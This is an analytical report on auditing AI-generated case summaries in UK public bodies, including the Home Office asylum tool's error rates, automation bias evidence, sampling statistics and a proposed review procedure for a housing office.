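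The sample needs enough summaries from each group that the manager wants to judge separately. If only 4% of applicants needed an interpreter, a sample of 200 summaries can give a good estimate of the rate for the whole office but almost no information about those applicants.

### Deciding what happens after a failure

When a summary fails, the office should correct it, tell whoever used it, and review any decision based on it. The manager also needs a rule for the tool as a whole, because without one staff can explain away each failure as an exception.

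Suppose the office wants to be fairly sure that fewer than 5% of the tool's summaries contain a serious error. It could check 59 summaries and accept the tool only if none contains one. But this rule would often reject a good tool, since one with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only about 55% of the time. Checking more summaries and allowing a few failures is fairer.

| Summaries checked | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if 5% are wrong | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong |
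|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 96% |

The manager has to choose the row before the check. If staff respond to a failure by drawing another 59 summaries, a tool with a 5% error rate gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises to nearly 10%. A new sample is reasonable after someone has changed the instructions or the model, because the new results then describe a different tool.

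### The Home Office pilot

The most closely documented check of AI case summaries in British government is the Home Office's test of its asylum interview tool, Asylum Case Summarisation. The test ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary.

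Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. These figures are based on times that staff logged themselves. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. The lack of references also slows checking, since a marker may have to search 50 pages for each claim.

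The evaluation checked a dip sample of decisions in both groups and found no effect on their quality. But specialists had already removed the bad summaries, 9% of the total, so the pilot tested the tool together with a full check. It can't show what would happen if caseworkers received those summaries too.

In the pilot's user survey, 6 of 26 respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 42%.

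The Home Office recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any wider rollout. A week before the launch, when an MP asked about error rates, the minister responsible still gave the pilot's figures in a written answer titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). The tool went live on 27 April 2026. The next day, in a second written answer with the same title, the minister wrote that the approach to evaluation and feedback "is being set out" (Norris, 2026).

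### The 203 checks after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. The department released the results in response to freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group used the results in a briefing, and Illingworth describes them in the article on asylum interviews.

| Review | Result | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| First | Passed | 139 |
| First | Failed | 45 |
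| First | Neither | 19 |
| Second | Failed | 30 of the 56 reviewed |

Illingworth reports that any summary that "fails or is flagged" goes to a second review, so the 19 are probably summaries that the first reviewers flagged but did not fail. If so, 64 summaries qualified for a second review, and 8 of them have no reported result. Those 8 may still have been waiting for review when the department replied.

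At the first review, 45 of 203 summaries failed, a rate of 22%. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the 95% range is about 17% to 28%. Counting all 19 unexplained summaries as failures would raise the rate to 32%.

The 30 summaries that failed the second review make up 54% of the 56 reviewed, but this isn't the tool's failure rate, because the first reviewers had already picked out those 56 as doubtful. The 30 failures are 15% of all 203 summaries, with a range of about 11% to 20%. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners cite both 22% and 15% as shares "not fit for use", but note that the exact procedure for failing a summary was unclear.

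The 15% figure may be too low because second reviewers saw only summaries that had failed or been flagged. They could clear those summaries but had no chance to catch any that the first reviewer had wrongly passed. If a second reviewer would have failed 10% of the 139 summaries that passed, there would be about 14 more failures, and the rate would be back at 22%.

Open Rights Group describe the later rates, 22% and 15%, as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The pilot logged 334 cases with the tool. If it produced about that many summaries, sampling error gives a range of about 6% to 13% around the 9%, so the 22% is clearly higher but the 15% is only just distinguishable. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information, while the later form made it harder to fail a summary for that reason. This change should have lowered the later rates, so it can't explain the rise,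 but harder cases or stricter reviewers could.

### What the 203 can't show without random selection

Open Rights Group call the check "dip sampling", a term that doesn't specify how the specialists chose the summaries. The range of 17% to 28% accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it doesn't cover any bias from the specialists concentrating on certain cases.

Suppose 10% of interviews are complex, and the tool fails on 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 8.5%. If reviewers took half their sample from the complex interviews, they would expect a failure rate of 22.5%, or about 46 of 203. The published result could therefore come from a tool no worse than the one in the pilot. It could also come from a much worse tool if the reviewers mostly checked short, simple interviews.

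If the choice wasn't random, the 45 failures still prove that faulty summaries occurred in live use, and reviewers could learn from them what tends to go wrong. But nobody could use them to estimate how many summaries are faulty overall or whether the tool is improving.

Open Rights Group puts more weight on the share checked, which it calculates as 0.3% of the summaries produced. The number of summaries is unpublished, so the group and Illingworth both estimate it from about 70,000 cases over four months. That estimate may be too high. Tuckett reports that the whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, although new claims have arrived since. But 203 randomly chosen summaries would give nearly the same precision for 20,000 cases as for 70,000. The low share is a problem mainly for smaller groups. If 5% of applicants came from one country, the sample would include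 about 10 of them.

Sampling is also a problem for the people whose summaries nobody checked, because it can measure how often the tool fails but corrects only the failures in the sample. In the pilot, the full check stopped every faulty summary that the specialists noticed.

### A form on which missing facts could not fail a summary

Under the Home Office rule that Illingworth quotes, specialists fail a summary if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency with the facts in the interview. The form's five criteria also include relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score.

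An applicant might say that police detained and beat them twice, the second time a week before the applicant left the country. A summary that describes the first detention correctly but omits the second would be consistent with the transcript, and a caseworker might also find it useful as an overview of the case. It could therefore pass, even though it leaves out what may be the strongest evidence of danger.

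The Home Office's form still lets a reviewer who notices such a gap fail the summary by judging it not useful. But that depends on what each reviewer considers useful for orientation, and two careful people could reach different verdicts on the same gap. The department's scale for human decisions is stricter, because a serious omission makes a decision unsatisfactory.

The 22% therefore probably understates the share of the 203 summaries that had a serious error or omission. The Home Office could check this without reading more transcripts, because its reviewers have already scored each summary for relevance. It could publish those scores and count how many of the 139 summaries that passed had a low score.

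### The Home Office's replies

A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The spokesperson also said that the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. Norris had told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Caseworkers who do so may notice an error in the summary, but the requirement doesn't change how many summaries contain errors.

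The department has no plans for an independent audit. Illingworth quotes its reason, which is that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a department inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists who checked a sample of 203 summaries failed far more than seven of them, so the inbox misses most problems and can't replace sampling.

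Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both of its asylum AI tools, so it is not a neutral source. It also states in its summary of findings that the summarisation tool has no quality assurance, although it mentions the checks by specialists in the same list. But the counts of passes and failures come from the Home Office, and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

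The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. Bot Mutiny also mentions an earlier finding by the inspector, Tuckett, that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". That finding was about the department's policy search tool, not the one that summarises interviews.

The tool may soon need a new check. Open Rights Group says it uses GPT-4o, while WIRED names GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January 2027. If the Home Office has to switch models, the 203 results will describe a version it no longer uses. A random sample of about 250 summaries from the new version would give a margin of error of five percentage points if the failure rate is near 20%.

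## Human review before staff act

An office depends on staff to check the summaries that nobody sampled before acting on them, as the Home Office does with its asylum caseworkers.

Suppose a housing caseworker is about to reject an application because the AI summary says the applicant never proved their income, but there is a payslip on page 30 of the file. To prevent the mistake, the caseworker needs access to the file, enough time to reach page 30, the skill to see that the payslip is sufficient proof, and a reason to doubt a sentence that sounds ordinary. Even after noticing the payslip, they may reject the application if a supervisor has to approve every departure from the summary.

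errors left = errors in summaries × (1 − share noticed × share of those corrected)

If 200 of the 2,000 housing summaries contain a serious error, and caseworkers notice 60% of the errors and correct 90% of those they notice, review reduces the number of summaries with serious errors from 200 to 92. The manager can't learn either percentage from a policy that only requires a person to be involved.

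### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The second is a particular danger with summaries, because a tidy summary doesn't prompt the caseworker to look for a missing payslip.

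*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the clearest estimate of the effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

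| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions may come from the help that right ones gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* avoids this problem by comparing 223 health professionals with their own baseline in a simulated test. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than the baseline, while right advice improved the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability can't exceed 100%). A tool can therefore improve decisions on average and still make people less accurate when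 its advice is wrong, which is when review is supposed to catch the error.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collects similar evidence from public bodies. London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode an algorithm, it was often to detain someone it had recommended releasing. Green concludes that people are bad at deciding when to override a machine. Most of this evidence concerns predictions, though, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up. Reviewers of summaries have a better chance of catching errors if they check the case file, where a housing caseworker can see, for example, whether there is a payslip.

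### When people did not simply defer

Experiments on decisions about teachers gave a different result. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, and a second experiment confirmed this. But participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert.

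*'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers with a mock system for predicting crime. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to question a finding that surprises them than one they expected. If housing staff already think of applicants as disorganised, they will probably query "handovers" as a cause sooner than "missing documents".

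Staff sometimes catch many of an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, and Green cites it as evidence that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of those scores. The staff could compare the score with a caller's account of the family.

Trials with language models are more recent and harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, some specialists received help from a chatbot that patients had used before the consultation. The researchers tested whether software could tell from the doctors' notes who had received this help. It did little better than guessing, and they found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence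 that the doctors did not copy the chatbot. The result suggests that doctors did not copy it wholesale, but they could still have missed a few of its errors, which would hardly affect a comparison of hundreds of notes.

People can also fail to benefit from a model's good output, so pairing the two doesn't automatically combine their strengths. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with only conventional resources.

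Okumura argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible than that of older tools. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly. The shopping experiment by Alessa and colleagues showed that a distorted summary can change readers' choices, but those readers didn't have to check it against anything. The most useful experiment for a housing office would be to give caseworkers faulty summaries along with the full files and count the errors they catch.

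### Saving reading time and reading everything

According to Norris, the Home Office requires asylum caseworkers to read all the evidence and checks whether they considered every document. Yet in the pilot, staff with summaries spent about a third less time reviewing transcripts. They could still have read everything if knowing the outline of a case helped them read faster or take fewer notes. If they saved the time by skipping pages, they were not following the requirement.

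The times that staff logged aren't enough to tell whether caseworkers with a summary read less of the transcript. The Home Office could test this by asking caseworkers with and without a summary a few questions about details that appear only in the transcript. If those with a summary did much worse, they probably read less of it.

Suppose a housing file takes 20 minutes to read and its summary takes two. A caseworker who reads both needs 22 minutes, unless the summary helps them read the file faster. If the manager expects 12 minutes per file and raises the daily target to match, staff can meet the target only by skipping pages. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, so the target would also make the remaining review less effective.

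An office can choose to read less where the stakes are low, such as when staff search old files for recurring problems. It should say which pages staff may skip and measure what they miss. For a decision about a person, the summary can still be useful as an index or a second look at the file, but the manager shouldn't expect it to save much time.

### The safeguarding tool

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) has recognised over-reliance on its summary tool but has not measured it. Illingworth quotes at length from the official transparency record that the DBS published for the tool in October 2026. About 16 triage staff, who look at each referral first, use the tool for about 1,200 cases a month. Each point in the summary cites its source document.

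The tool uses one model to write the summary, one to describe images and one to search for relevant passages. An error in the image description or the search could therefore leave a fact out of the input to the model that writes the summary.

The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if it had chosen the 140 cases at random and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2% by the rule of three, or about 26 referrals a month.

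The record lists the risk that caseworkers "may place undue reliance on AI generated summaries". Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. The objection slightly undervalues quality assurance, which could show whether the instruction works if the DBS measured how many errors its staff caught and published the result.

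Staff seem to have enough time to read each case properly. Each person handles about 75 cases a month, or three or four a day, which would leave roughly two hours per case if they did nothing else. According to the record, triage staff still review the evidence and make all decisions.

The more serious weakness is that wrongly closed cases are harder to catch than wrongly pursued ones. According to the DBS, its first stage establishes whether a case falls within its legal powers, including whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm. If the DBS later intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can point out a false allegation. But if the summary omits the page with the strongest evidence and the case is closed at the first stage, the DBS sends no such letter and probably nobody notices the mistake.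 Quality checks should therefore sample closed cases separately and start from the referral documents.

### What the rules require

Green found 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. An office can satisfy the first type by having someone approve every machine decision. The last seven say reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information, but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

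The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, uses similar language. Its fourth principle is "You have meaningful human control at the right stage", and others require officials to know the limits of AI and to have the right assurance in place. The Playbook is policy, not legislation, but Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion by three barristers, argues that it is relevant to how existing law applies when departments use AI.

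The opinion's main arguments come from public law, the rules that courts use to review official decisions. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises them.

- A department must make reasonable enquiries before it acts, which lawyers call the Tameside duty. Here the enquiries would cover accuracy, bias, the effect on decisions and whether another method would save as much time.
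- Decision-makers must consider all the material evidence, and may fail to do so if they read only a summary.
- A decision can be unlawful if it depends on an important factual mistake.
- Fairness requires the Home Office to tell asylum applicants about the AI and give them the summary.

These are arguments from lawyers commissioned by a campaign group, not a court ruling. The instruction to read everything partly answers the second point if staff follow it. It doesn't answer the fourth, because applicants still don't see the summary.

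People who don't know about a tool can't challenge its errors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware of AI that affects them, and that gaps in British law will leave some without redress. Since February 2024, the government has required departments to publish transparency records, but Illingworth notes that neither of the Home Office's asylum tools is on the register.

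Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can understand the output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing asylum claims and eligibility for public benefits, although an exemption for preparatory tasks may cover some summaries. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until December 2027 at the latest. An office in the EU should confirm which date now applies.

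Breaches would be hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a single decision rarely shows that bias influenced the result, because an official may have agreed with the machine for good reasons. Experts would need records of many decisions, and could check the time stamps for signs of inattention. If a housing caseworker regularly approved 50-page files within a minute of opening the summary, that pattern would suggest inattention.

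Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it, provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and obtain public review and approval. This moves the burden from the caseworker to the organisation that chose the tool. The housing office would still have to decide how its staff should review each summary.

### Which review designs help

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people are less likely to over-rely on a machine's recommendation if they are asked to decide before seeing it. In the housing office, the caseworker would read the file, write down the main facts and a provisional decision, and then open the summary. This would take up most of the reading time the summary could have saved. Caseworkers may also become attached to their first view, since the Dutch officers followed advice mainly when it confirmed what they already thought. A second person should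 therefore review any disagreement between the caseworker's view and the summary that could change the decision.

Links to source passages take less work, and some evidence supports them. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone, although explanations can also increase over-reliance. A link to the exact line makes checking easy, but a paragraph on why the model reached its conclusion may only make the conclusion more persuasive. Links should help staff miss fewer wrong statements, but they won't reveal that a page is missing.

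The manager can test reviewers by planting errors in summaries. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The housing manager could take 40 closed files, put one serious error in each summary and mix these summaries with unaltered ones. Using closed files keeps the planted errors from affecting applicants. If caseworkers find 28 of the 40 errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Half of the errors should be omissions, counted separately, and some should fit what staff already believe. Staff should know that the office runs these tests. Planted errors should be rare, because people search harder when half the summaries are wrong.

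A recorded reason is more useful than a ticked "I agree" box. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that having to answer to others reduces automation bias. But caseworkers can paste the same sentence every time, so the form should ask for the file entry that supports the decision and the entry that counts most strongly against it. An auditor can then look for repeated wording and open the cited entries.

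The office should also keep the model's original text next to the final version. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that California prosecutors filed documents containing falsehoods in four cases after using AI to write or proofread. Madison Maxwell, who oversaw three of the cases, says she still can't tell for certain which errors were her own. In a sworn declaration arguing against sanctions, she says that her office had no AI policy or training and that her supervisor refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. The district attorney's office did not immediately respond to these accusations. If her account is right, she knew about the errors but couldn't correct them promptly. A supervisor acting alone therefore shouldn't be able to stop a caseworker from correcting a decision.

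The applicant may be the best reviewer, because they know facts such as whether they sent a payslip. EIN reports the barristers' view that access matters most for the interview summaries, which contain sensitive information that applicants are well placed to correct. Applicants are much less able to correct the office's account of its own work, such as why an inspector was unavailable. Some will also need an interpreter or more time. Caseworkers should therefore still check summaries that are sent to applicants, and shouldn't treat an applicant's silence as agreement.

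### A procedure for the housing office

The manager may want to use the summary to look for problems, change a process or make a decision about a person. Before the manager uses it to look for problems, the analyst who ran the model should take these steps.

1. Confirm from the software's log that all 2,000 files went in.
2. Recount the totals from the table of labels, then rerun the request with the files in a different order.
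3. Read the files marked "other" and 20 random late files, looking for problems that the summary leaves out.
4. Change the title to "problems recorded most often in late files".

The analyst signs the result. If files or labels are missing, or the order changes between runs, nobody uses the ranking until the analyst has fixed the problem. After that, the manager may use it to decide what to investigate, but not to issue an instruction.

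Changing a process affects every future applicant, so it requires more work.

1. Caseworkers label a random sample of late and on-time files without seeing the model's labels, and the analyst corrects the counts.
2. The analyst compares late and on-time applications of similar complexity.
3. The manager lists the premises of the proposed change with the evidence for each, including the office's legal authority.
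4. Caseworkers and a few applicants comment on whether the change could work and whom it would burden.
5. One team tries the change for a fixed period, with a limit set in advance on the number of applicants who give up.

The analyst signs off on the figures and the manager on the decision. The change stops if the 95% range for the risk ratio includes 1, if nobody can show that the office has the authority to make it, or if the trial exceeds its limit. The rule requiring complete documents at intake would stop at step 2.

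For a decision about a person, one caseworker is responsible from start to finish.

1. Read the whole file, then write down the main facts, a provisional decision and the entries that support it.
2. Open the summary, look for anything it adds, contradicts or leaves out, and settle each difference from the file.
3. If a difference that could change the decision remains, ask a second caseworker to read the file without the summary.
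4. Before refusing an application, tell the applicant that the office used AI and send them the summary, with a deadline for corrections.
5. Give reasons that cite entries in the file, never the summary or the ranking. The fact that 60% of late applications had missing documents is no evidence that this applicant failed to send a payslip.

The caseworker who read the file signs the decision. The caseworker can't refuse an application while a page is missing, a difference is unresolved or the deadline for corrections hasn't passed, but none of these should delay urgent help such as temporary accommodation. The first three steps and the last also apply when the caseworker closes a case without action, because the applicant may never learn what the summary left out.

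Any caseworker who finds a serious error in a summary can stop its use without a supervisor's approval. If five summaries in a random sample of 181 fail, the manager must suspend the tool until someone has changed it and a new sample has passed.
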